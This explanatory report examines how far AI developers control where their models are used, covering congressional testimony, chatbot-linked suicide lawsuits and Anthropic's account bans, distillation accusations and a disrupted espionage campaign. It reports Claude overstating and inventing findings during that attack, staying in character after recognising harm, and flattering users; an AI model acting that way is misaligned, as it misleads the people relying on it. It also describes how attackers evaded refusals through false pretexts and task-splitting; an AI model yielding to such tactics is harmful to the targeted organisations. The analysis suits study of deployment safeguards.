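# Whether AI developers can control where their systems are used

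## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Control over deployment is an AI developer's ability to decide who uses its system, what tasks they use it for, and what other machines are connected to it. People who think that warnings about AI overstate the danger often take this control for granted. They reason that AI will go only into the applications we allow, so a society that keeps it away from weapons and power stations has little to fear from it.

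When a clinic uses AI to draft letters to patients, the company that trained the underlying model is the developer, and the clinic, which puts the model to work on a particular task, is the deployer. One company can be both. The model is probably a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and leaves the choice of task to whoever instructs it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private, and they or a cloud company run a hosted model, to which the clinic sends requests over the internet. Other developers publish the weights. The clinic can download one of these open-weight models and run it on its own machines without telling the developer what it is using the model for.

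Developers limit use mainly through usage policies, which are written rules on what people may use the model for, and safeguards, which are technical measures that enforce limits. Examples of safeguards are training that makes the model decline certain requests and filters that block them. Limits are harder to draw for an agent, which acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, than for a chatbot that only returns text.

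### Dally's argument

The clearest attributed version of the claim comes from Bill Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs processors that developers use to train and run AI models. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (Dally, 2023), given to a United States Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023 at a hearing about possible AI legislation, he responded to the fear that the largest future models would become an "artificial general intelligence" (roughly, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and escape human control. He called this science fiction. He wrote that an AI trained to answer questions might explain how to fly an aircraft but has no means of taking one over. In his account, an AI "resides exactly where we put it", can do only what its engineers train it to do, and can affect only what its outputs connect to.

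Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system stays where people put it.
2. It can do only what the people who train it train it to do.
3. It can affect only the things that people connect to its outputs.
4. So people settle, by placing, training and connecting a system, how much that system can affect.
5. So humans will always decide how much power AI has.

The premise about connections is the strongest. According to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Dally told the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, that a program takes an input and produces an output, and that if nobody connects anything harmful to the output, the program cannot cause that harm. Where the possible harm is grave, he wanted a human being between the output and the harm. The premise is close to true by definition, but how reassuring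 it is depends on what counts as a connection, because a person who reads an answer is also connected to the output. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the same hearing that his company's chatbot screens for questions about how to build a bomb, a precaution that makes sense only because readers can act on what they read.

Developers no longer build only systems that answer questions. In a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a user who states an intention and a computer that works out a plan and "uses whatever tools it needs to use". Such a system, called an agent, can affect only what its tools reach, but a web browser lets it reach a great deal.

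The premise about training is weaker, partly because of what Dally himself said. He conceded that "frontier" models, meaning a coming generation far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect. Three years later, developers sell models of that generation, so his exception now covers the most important products. Stuart Russell (2023), a computer scientist who testified to the senators that July, had gone further, writing that the internal principles on which large language models operate are unknown and that this causes severe problems for safety and regulation.

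A small example came up at the September hearing. Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot to about 20,000 people when a New York Times journalist spent two hours talking with it, and the chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Smith said that the journalist had set out to break the system, that Microsoft had not envisioned such a use, and that the company fixed the problem the next day. Microsoft had not trained the chatbot to give such advice, so "only what we train it to do" is too strong. The episode does little to weaken Dally's point about aircraft, though, because the chatbot could not control anything beyond the conversation.

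A larger difficulty is that Dally uses "we" in two senses. When he writes that "we" decide on an AI's tasks and then train it, he can only mean the people who build it. Nvidia reads him the same way in its own summary of the testimony, writing that developers set limits on models when they train them and define their outputs. But when he concludes that "we humans will always decide how much decision-making power to cede", "we" means everybody. The premises show at most that somebody decides what each system does and has access to. Drivers in a city each pick a route without any of them deciding how much traffic there is, and in the same way, these separate decisions don't amount to humanity deciding anything together.

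In most cases, Nvidia does not belong even to the narrower "we". In CSIS's public conversation *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, Huang described the company as a platform on which somebody has to create software and applications for each industry. The people who deploy AI systems are mostly Nvidia's customers, or those customers' own customers.

The argument extends from the engineers to humanity only if the people who build and place AI systems answer to everyone else, or if everyone else can stop them. Dally offers some support for this elsewhere in the testimony. He points out that medicine, lending and aviation already have their own laws and licences, with no exemption for AI, and he supports licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors. This is a reasonable case that a government can govern uses inside regulated industries, but it falls well short of justifying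 the word "always" in the claim.

### The genie and the chokepoint

Near the end of the same testimony, Dally argues that safe AI needs the cooperation of every major power, for two reasons. First, "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because researchers publish their algorithms, many developers release their models openly, and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. Second, no nation, and certainly no company, controls a "chokepoint", a single point of supply through which all AI development must pass. Under questioning, he added that the weights of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive, and that people who cannot create a model in the United States will create it somewhere else.

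Dally's two statements, that an AI system stays exactly where we put it and that the genie has left the bottle, seem to conflict, but they are consistent if "we" means whoever holds a copy. It takes a person to copy a model onto a USB drive and carry it off, and the model then stays where that person puts it. Dally may well have meant something like this. On this reading, however, his reassurance covers only machines that act by themselves. It does not cover a person who puts a copy to a use that the developer, or a parliament, would have forbidden.

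Dally proposed that governments regulate use and deployment, which he thought they could do effectively, and leave the creation of models mostly alone. He also wrote that rules would not be effective unless every major power took part. Together, these claims weaken "humans will always decide" to "humans could decide, if the major powers agreed on how". That may be true, but it depends on successful diplomacy, which the design of software does not guarantee.

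His employer, a chip company, benefits if legislators believe both that AI is harmless where it is located and that limits on chip sales would only send buyers to competitors. This doesn't make either claim false, but it is a reason to ask for separate evidence for each.

### Three different claims

Much of the disagreement about whether AI will go only where "we" allow comes from conflating three claims. The first is that an AI system cannot leave the setting in which people put it. The second is that a developer can choose what people use its models for. The third is that a society can choose which uses of AI it will have. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a spreadsheet program stays on the computer where it is installed, but its developer has no say in whether a customer uses it for a charity's accounts or for fraud. A developer with firm control over its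 model might sell it for a purpose that most citizens would ban.

People in the chip industry disagree about the claim concerning machines. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known optimist. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and warned policymakers against acting on "science fiction". As Axios reports the interview, he offered little argument beyond saying that the feared scenarios have not materialised and that scaring people away from AI is the greater danger. He was dismissive again in September. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* notes that he sells more chips as AI grows and faces fewer restrictions, but also quotes a business professor, Erik Gordon, who considers him a sincere optimist. People who don't sell chips can be confident too. Shibu (2025), in *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*, reports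 that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expected people to remain in charge even of superintelligent AI, as a boss is in charge of staff.

Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, is less sure. Arm licenses its processor designs to many of the world's chip firms, including Nvidia, so he has a comparable stake in AI's growth. UKTN's *Arm CEO* reports that when asked in December 2023 what kept him awake, he named the prospect of humans losing control over the machines. "You need some override, some backdoor," he said, so that people can shut a system down. Smith had asked the senators for something similar, a safety brake on any AI that controls an electricity grid or a water supply, comparable to the circuit breaker in a house. Neither man said that systems were already escaping, but both treat control as something engineers have to design, install and maintain, whereas Dally presents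 it as a fact about software.

It is sometimes hard to separate what a system does from what people do with it. The World Economic Forum (2025) published a list of proposed prohibitions for AI systems. Two of them, against making copies of themselves and against breaking into computers, plainly concern the system's conduct. A third prohibits advising on weapons of mass destruction. A system could do that by answering a malicious person's question without escaping, so confidence that no AI will escape does not protect against this harm.

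The choice between companies and societies depends partly on who can decide and partly on who ought to. *Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left to private companies?* (2026), an Irish Times opinion piece on lethal autonomous weapons, expresses doubt that a firm devoted mainly to its own interests and profits should make that decision, and calls for global regulation based on human rights. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified alongside Dally and Smith, wanted lawmakers to ask whether particular AI systems should exist at all before discussing guardrails. He would prohibit practices including emotion recognition and predictive policing. Hartzog and the opinion piece both assume that a society can choose, but neither gives any reason to think that a developer can.

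### Five conditions for a developer's control

Suppose a developer decides that nobody shall use its model to write fraudulent letters in a bank's name. What could defeat that decision?

Control first requires visibility, meaning that the maker (a developer, chip company or cloud company) can tell uses apart. A developer may be unable to tell a fraudster's request from a real bank employee's, just as a shopkeeper may sell the same kitchen knife to a cook and an attacker. At the hearing, Smith described two aids to visibility: classifiers, which are programs that sort incoming questions and flag dangerous ones, and the "know your customer" checks that banks use to establish who their clients are. Both leave gaps. When Smith said that Bing's chatbot had an age limit, Senator Josh Hawley objected that a child can type in any age. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how anyone could know what people load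 onto a device that is no longer online, and Hartzog agreed that there are limits to what anyone will ever know.

To control where its system is used, a developer must be able to stop a use as well as see it, a condition this report calls refusal. A bank can block a stolen card within minutes, but it has no way to stop a thief from spending stolen banknotes. Microsoft could correct its chatbot the day after the journalist's conversation because the company ran the service that handled every later conversation.

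Control over a use requires exclusivity, meaning that nobody else supplies the same thing or a good enough substitute. Without it, a fraudster whom one developer turns away may go to another. Dally made a similar argument when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will get chips from another company. Smith replied that a company should turn down sales that would help people abuse the rights of others, even if it loses business. That is hard to fault as ethics, but it doesn't address whether turning down the sale would prevent the abuse. A developer without exclusivity can keep its own product out of a use, but the use may still go ahead.

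Developers can control where an AI system is used only as long as it stays where they put it, a condition called containment. Containment can fail if an agent acts beyond the limits that people set for it or if a person copies the weights. Dally's sentence about AI residing where we put it concerns the first kind of failure, and his remark about the USB drive concerns the second.

Last, control requires authority, which means that nobody can overrule the developer. Smith himself proposed giving up some of this authority through a licence that the most advanced models would need before release, much as a new aircraft needs certification before an airline may fly it. A government could then block a use that the developer wants. A government might also insist on a use that the developer has ruled out.

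How much each condition matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer that keeps a model to itself has no customers to monitor or refuse, so only containment, exclusivity and freedom from coercion matter. One that only wants to avoid contributing to a harmful use does not need exclusivity. But a developer that wants to prevent a use altogether while selling the model for other purposes needs all five conditions. Strength in one does not make up for the lack of another, since even the best filter has no effect on a copy that somebody runs on a private machine.

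Even if a developer meets all five conditions, it has only the power to keep its model out of a use. It may not exercise that power when the use pays well. Hartzog thought the industry has no incentive to give up money for the good of society.

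## ChatGPT as a confidant: who chooses the use of a general-purpose model

Dally's argument depends on engineers deciding what an AI system is for before they train it, and for many systems they do. Suppose a hospital wants software that finds tumours in scans. Engineers collect thousands of scans, ask radiologists to mark the ones that show a tumour, and train a model to output a single number for each new scan, the probability that it shows a tumour. The choice of data and output fixes the task, so nobody can use this model to plan a holiday or console a widower. A doctor might still misuse the number, say by trusting it on a type of scan that the engineers never included.

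Developers of a general-purpose model first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, including medical textbooks and advice columns. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer the way they prefer. They give it extra training on some tasks, especially programming, and train it to decline others. But they never write a complete list of tasks, because much of the product's value is that users can bring tasks nobody at the company thought of. Users can also change the task from one request to the next.

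People can use a general-purpose model for emotional support even if its developer did not design it for that purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that Claude is "not designed for emotional support and connection". The post analyses 131,484 conversations in which people sought personal advice, counselling, company and the like from Claude. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the post the company's first formal acknowledgement of this use.

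### What people use chatbots for

Developers learn how people use their models partly by sampling conversations and counting the uses. In the largest such count for ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They followed the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time they estimate about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it.

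OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* draws on 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans. Automated tools sorted the conversations, so no researcher read a message. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. The tools classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing (getting the model to produce something, such as a draft or a program) and 11% as expressing, which covers personal reflection and play.

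People appear to confide in ChatGPT in only a small share of their messages. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary, classifies 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role-play. It lists the idea of AI as therapist and companion among myths. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is nearly 48 million a day.

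Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports a similar share, found by a different method. The study used a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from free and ordinary paid accounts over 13 days in April 2025. A small Claude model screened out requests to produce content, such as stories or advertisements, then sorted the remaining conversations into categories that included counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice and companionship. Conversations of these kinds made up 2.9% of the sample, with companionship and role-play together under 0.5%. The 2.9% is approximate, since the model's choice of category matched that of three people 84.3% of the time when they labelled 100 conversations by hand. It also covers only a service for adults.

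Two studies from 2026 suggest larger shares, though neither is directly comparable. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classed roughly 6% of these as requests for guidance on what the person should do in their own life. That category includes career moves and personal finance, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% doesn't mean emotional use doubled.

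The other study shares its main title with the OpenAI economists' paper. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, conversations that combined a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew to a fifth or more of use. People who donate their chats may not be typical, but the finding makes confiding harder to count as a separate activity, because these users often confided while asking for something else.

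How common mental-health use appears also depends on whether one counts messages or people. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 26.7% of its survey respondents had used ChatGPT for mental-health support. That share would include someone who asks about panic attacks twice a year and about spreadsheets every day, even though mental-health questions make up very few of that person's messages.

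### A small share of 800 million people

The most serious conversations are much rarer. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the share of its weekly users who show signs of acute distress. The numbers of people below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which applied OpenAI's estimates to roughly 800 million weekly users.

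| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

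One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The table also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Many of these people would have been in distress without it, and some may have been better off for having it to talk to. The table does show that a use accounting for one message in two thousand involves more people each week than live in many large cities.

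OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures a lot. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 1.2 million of 800 million users write about suicidal plans in a given week, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.08 million people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly. The wrong flags are tolerable if a flag only makes the model answer more carefully, but if a flag closed the account or alerted a parent, the company would do this to hundreds of thousands of people by mistake.

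### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that Raine began using the chatbot for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began to discuss suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They are suing for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

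Two of the allegations concern OpenAI's control over how ChatGPT was used. In *Objection*, a commentary fiercely critical of OpenAI, Orlins recounts the complaint's allegation that the company's own monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Bloomberg Government reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of having technology that blocks users who seek copyrighted material and choosing not to apply it to conversations about self-harm. If a court accepts both allegations, the case will be an example of a developer that had a good deal of control and did not use it.

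OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing quoted by Thubron, the company blames "unintended use, unforeseeable use" among other things, and points out that its terms forbid users to seek advice on suicide. According to Orlins, OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he bypassed its safeguards by saying he was building a character for a story. If that is true, it shows a limit on what developers can see, because a novelist and a boy in danger can type the same sentence.

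"Unforeseeable" is harder to accept, at least in its everyday sense, because a company that writes a rule against a use has foreseen it. OpenAI itself refers to its "longstanding" safety tests for suicide and self-harm. It may not have foreseen how long and intimate such conversations would become, but whether that helps OpenAI legally is for the court to decide.

Other suits describe a similar drift from ordinary use. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claim that for nearly three years their son asked ChatGPT occasional questions about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot led him from Stoicism to nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. He died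 in April. These are one side's claims, but if they are roughly right, it is difficult to identify the message at which the chatbot stopped acting as a philosophy tutor.

The plaintiffs' lawyers reject the idea that users alone chose this use. In their memorandum for the petition, which the San Francisco Superior Court granted in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that foster dependency. They cite a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels. This objection is serious because a developer that gives its product a warm manner and a memory makes users more likely to confide in it, even if the developer never lists confiding as a purpose. The general-purpose argument survives in a weaker form, in which users choose the task but the developer's design influences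 their choice.

No court has yet decided who is right, as far as the reporting shows. The February 2026 order put 12 cases, including Raine, under common management over Matthew Raine's opposition. It paused them until a judge was assigned and made no finding on the allegations. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, report that eight state attorneys general also each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious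 risks.

### Changing the model after the use appears

In Dally's defense, OpenAI and Anthropic both noticed an unplanned use and responded to it. Because they host their models, they can see patterns in what people ask and correct the model for later conversations, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot.

OpenAI used this power repeatedly in the months after the Raines sued. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that the company was starting to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. For the October update, it wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, had clinicians draft ideal answers and rate the chatbot's responses, and trained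 the model accordingly.

OpenAI estimates that responses that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in conversations about self-harm and suicide. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 630 difficult responses of this kind found 52% fewer undesired answers. The improvement is probably real because both methods showed one, but OpenAI set the standard and reported the results, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The new model still failed about one time in eleven on an automated test that OpenAI had filled with hard cases.

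Anthropic's 2026 study followed the same order of events. It found that Claude flattered users or agreed with them too readily in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Anthropic built practice scenarios from the patterns that triggered this behavior and trained its next models on them. Claude Opus 4.7 then did this half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance, though Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training data.

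In each case, the developer added the control after people had started using the model that way. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release model tests almost three years after ChatGPT launched and six months after Adam Raine died. Developers can shorten this delay by monitoring use more closely, but they can't remove it because they can't observe a use before it begins.

The changes also mostly affected how ChatGPT responds to people who confide in it, and OpenAI did not try to stop them from doing so. It wrote that the chatbot can offer "a supportive space", and tried to make it a safer one. There are decent reasons to allow this use. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and a flat refusal would leave them with less support. OpenAI went further for minors. Thubron reports that it stopped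 ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, then relaxed its restrictions on mental-health topics a month later. How well such a rule works depends on how accurately OpenAI can identify users under 18.

Refusing service to particular people is no more reliable. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the account of a user its systems had flagged for planning gun violence, but that she opened a second one. The company says it discovered the second account only after she was accused of a mass shooting.

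Training can sometimes make a whole use rare. Romantic and sexual role-play accounts for less than 0.1% of Claude conversations, which Anthropic attributes to training that actively discourages it. This is the best evidence here that a developer can decide whether a use exists on its own service, though this use is fairly easy to recognise. Claude's logs don't record how many of the people it discouraged went to a chatbot that another company built for such role-play.

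## Claude as a hosted service: who gets access and for what

A developer that hosts its own model has a better chance than most of making Dally's claim true. Outside special arrangements such as classified government networks, requests to Claude pass through systems where Anthropic can screen or decline them, or cut off the account that sent them. Hosting also keeps the weights private, which provides much of the containment a developer needs. Anthropic still has to find out who its customers are and what they are doing.

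### The levers, from sign-up to ban

Anthropic's control over how Claude is used begins with its usage policy and with terms that name the places where it does not offer Claude. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in an archive of company policies, quotes a clause under which Anthropic may "block or modify model outputs" when a request breaks the policy. These documents do not stop anyone who is willing to lie, but they give Anthropic a contractual ground for turning away a customer who has broken no law.

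Developers can get some clue to who a customer is and where from a payment card, an email address and an internet connection. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes systems that can require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. The company bans accounts that fail to provide it. But people can fake or borrow all of these. RTÉ reported that some users in China reach Claude and ChatGPT through VPN services, which can make a connection appear to come from another country.

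Claude is trained to decline some requests from customers who already have access, but this works only if the harm is apparent in the conversation. Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles and talk through them with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but its instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, so Claude could not detect the deception from a conversation alone. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did identify the harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character anyway.

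Filters on requests and answers let Anthropic see how its models are used and refuse some requests. A researcher outside the United States who was planning genetic changes to a dangerous bird flu virus used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models on offer, because the filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged the help they gave to be mainly clerical. The filters did little to obstruct two other researchers, who were redesigning toxins. The same research can lead to painkillers or to poisons, and Anthropic concedes that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such fields.

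Stricter filters also affect legitimate customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had promised to notify people when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns.

Monitoring many requests over time can reveal misuse that a single request would not. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training material.

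Anthropic can refuse service by banning accounts, and it does so on a large scale. Its *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025. One operator can open thousands of accounts, so this sixteenfold increase in bans does not mean that misuse grew as much. Some bans were mistakes. About one in ten of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 succeeded.

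In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not sell it. The operator returned within days. The platform's developers had also built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Even a permanent ban would therefore have left those researchers with another supplier, a problem that better enforcement at Anthropic cannot fix.

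### Excluding companies by their owners

Anthropic already prohibited the use of Claude in China when it published *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* on 4 September 2025, but Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule therefore covers ownership as well as location. It excludes any organisation, wherever it operates, that is controlled by companies from unsupported regions. This includes any organisation that such companies own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A software firm in Singapore would lose access if a Beijing company held 60% of it, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

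Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary's work with Claude might end up serving the military. Subsidiaries could also use Claude to improve competing models.

Anthropic's ownership test was new, but OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China either, as RTÉ noted. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstated things a little when it called Anthropic's policy the first time a US AI company had limited sales to the country.

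The rule shows that a developer can formally decide who its customers are. It probably kept out companies that honour contracts or fear the embarrassment of breaking them, but it could not keep out companies willing to hide who they were. Anthropic's reports from the following year describe many such companies.

### Copying Claude through its answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently, and it does not require access to the strong model's weights.

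On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations from other firms. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

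Anthropic's later counts were higher. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and it attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks to DeepSeek, up from 150,000 in the first report. The September report covers seven laboratories in all.

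Anthropic had added filters and stricter checks in the meantime. It is unclear from the counts whether the copying grew despite these measures or Anthropic got better at detecting it. Either way, if Anthropic's attributions are right, the exclusion did not stop these companies from using Claude.

Anthropic reports that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests for Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user apparently did not know that Claude was involved. Anthropic had written its ownership rule partly to prevent such uses of Claude.

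### Replies and doubts

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot declined to comment in September, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another of the seven, did not respond to a request made outside business hours.

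The denials come mainly from the Chinese government, whose Commerce Ministry said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis". The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, and that China insisted its AI sector had progressed independently. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* adds that the White House named Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, as the model Moonshot had distilled. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus, a less capable line.

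Tian Feng, a Chinese expert, gave the state-run Global Times a fuller rebuttal. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote him calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder", and he points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

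He is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic openly distils its own models. Anthropic objects to others distilling its models without permission and under false identities. Even Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a sceptic of restrictions, gives that objection some support. According to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Huang defended distillation as a way of learning but said that people who violate privacy or contracts should be held accountable.

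Others find the complaint inconsistent. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* discusses it alongside lawsuits in which music publishers allege that Anthropic copied lyrics without a licence to train Claude. Anthropic is contesting those lawsuits on fair use grounds. The comparison is awkward for the company, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

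A better reason for caution is that Anthropic holds most of the evidence. Outsiders see totals and a description of the methods, but cannot examine the logs. The company competes with the firms it accuses, and it cites distillation in arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China. It has also asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible. US security agencies have made similar accusations, which adds some weight. Chinese developers probably used large networks of false accounts, but how much Claude's outputs contributed to the resulting models is much less certain. Anthropic's counts of exchanges do not measure the two things that, as 林 notes, determine a company's dependence on Claude: what share of its service it forwards and how much the outside training data improves its models.

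If the accusations are broadly correct, hosting kept Claude's weights under Anthropic's control but did not stop competitors from acquiring some of its abilities through its answers. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled in this way. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, so that the transcripts are less useful for training. This protects exclusivity more directly than any of the measures above, but it also gives honest customers less of the reasoning to check.

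### A spying campaign found partway through

Within about two weeks of announcing the ownership rule, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

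Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic had trained it to avoid such behaviour, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The trained refusals failed because this hid the attack's purpose from Claude.

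Monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity that refusals had failed to stop, but by then the group had already broken into some of its targets. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Banning an account ends its use of Claude, but it does not retrieve stolen data or cut off access to a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed lasting access to other teams.

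Anthropic could see the group's requests and their pace in its own records. The pace peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person typing. The company validated "a handful of successful intrusions". It could not see anything the group did without Claude, including any use of other developers' models.

Even the records it did have needed checking, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work.

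Other people can verify less because the report names no victims and does not set out the evidence for blaming the Chinese state. MITRE, which catalogues hacking techniques, describes the campaign more cautiously as "likely China nexus".

### Access by invitation

A company looking for weaknesses in its own software asks for much the same help as an attacker, so the two are hard to tell apart using refusals and filters based on the content of a request. Anthropic therefore began choosing which customers could use its strongest cyber capabilities. This gives it visibility into who is using them and lets it refuse everyone else by default.

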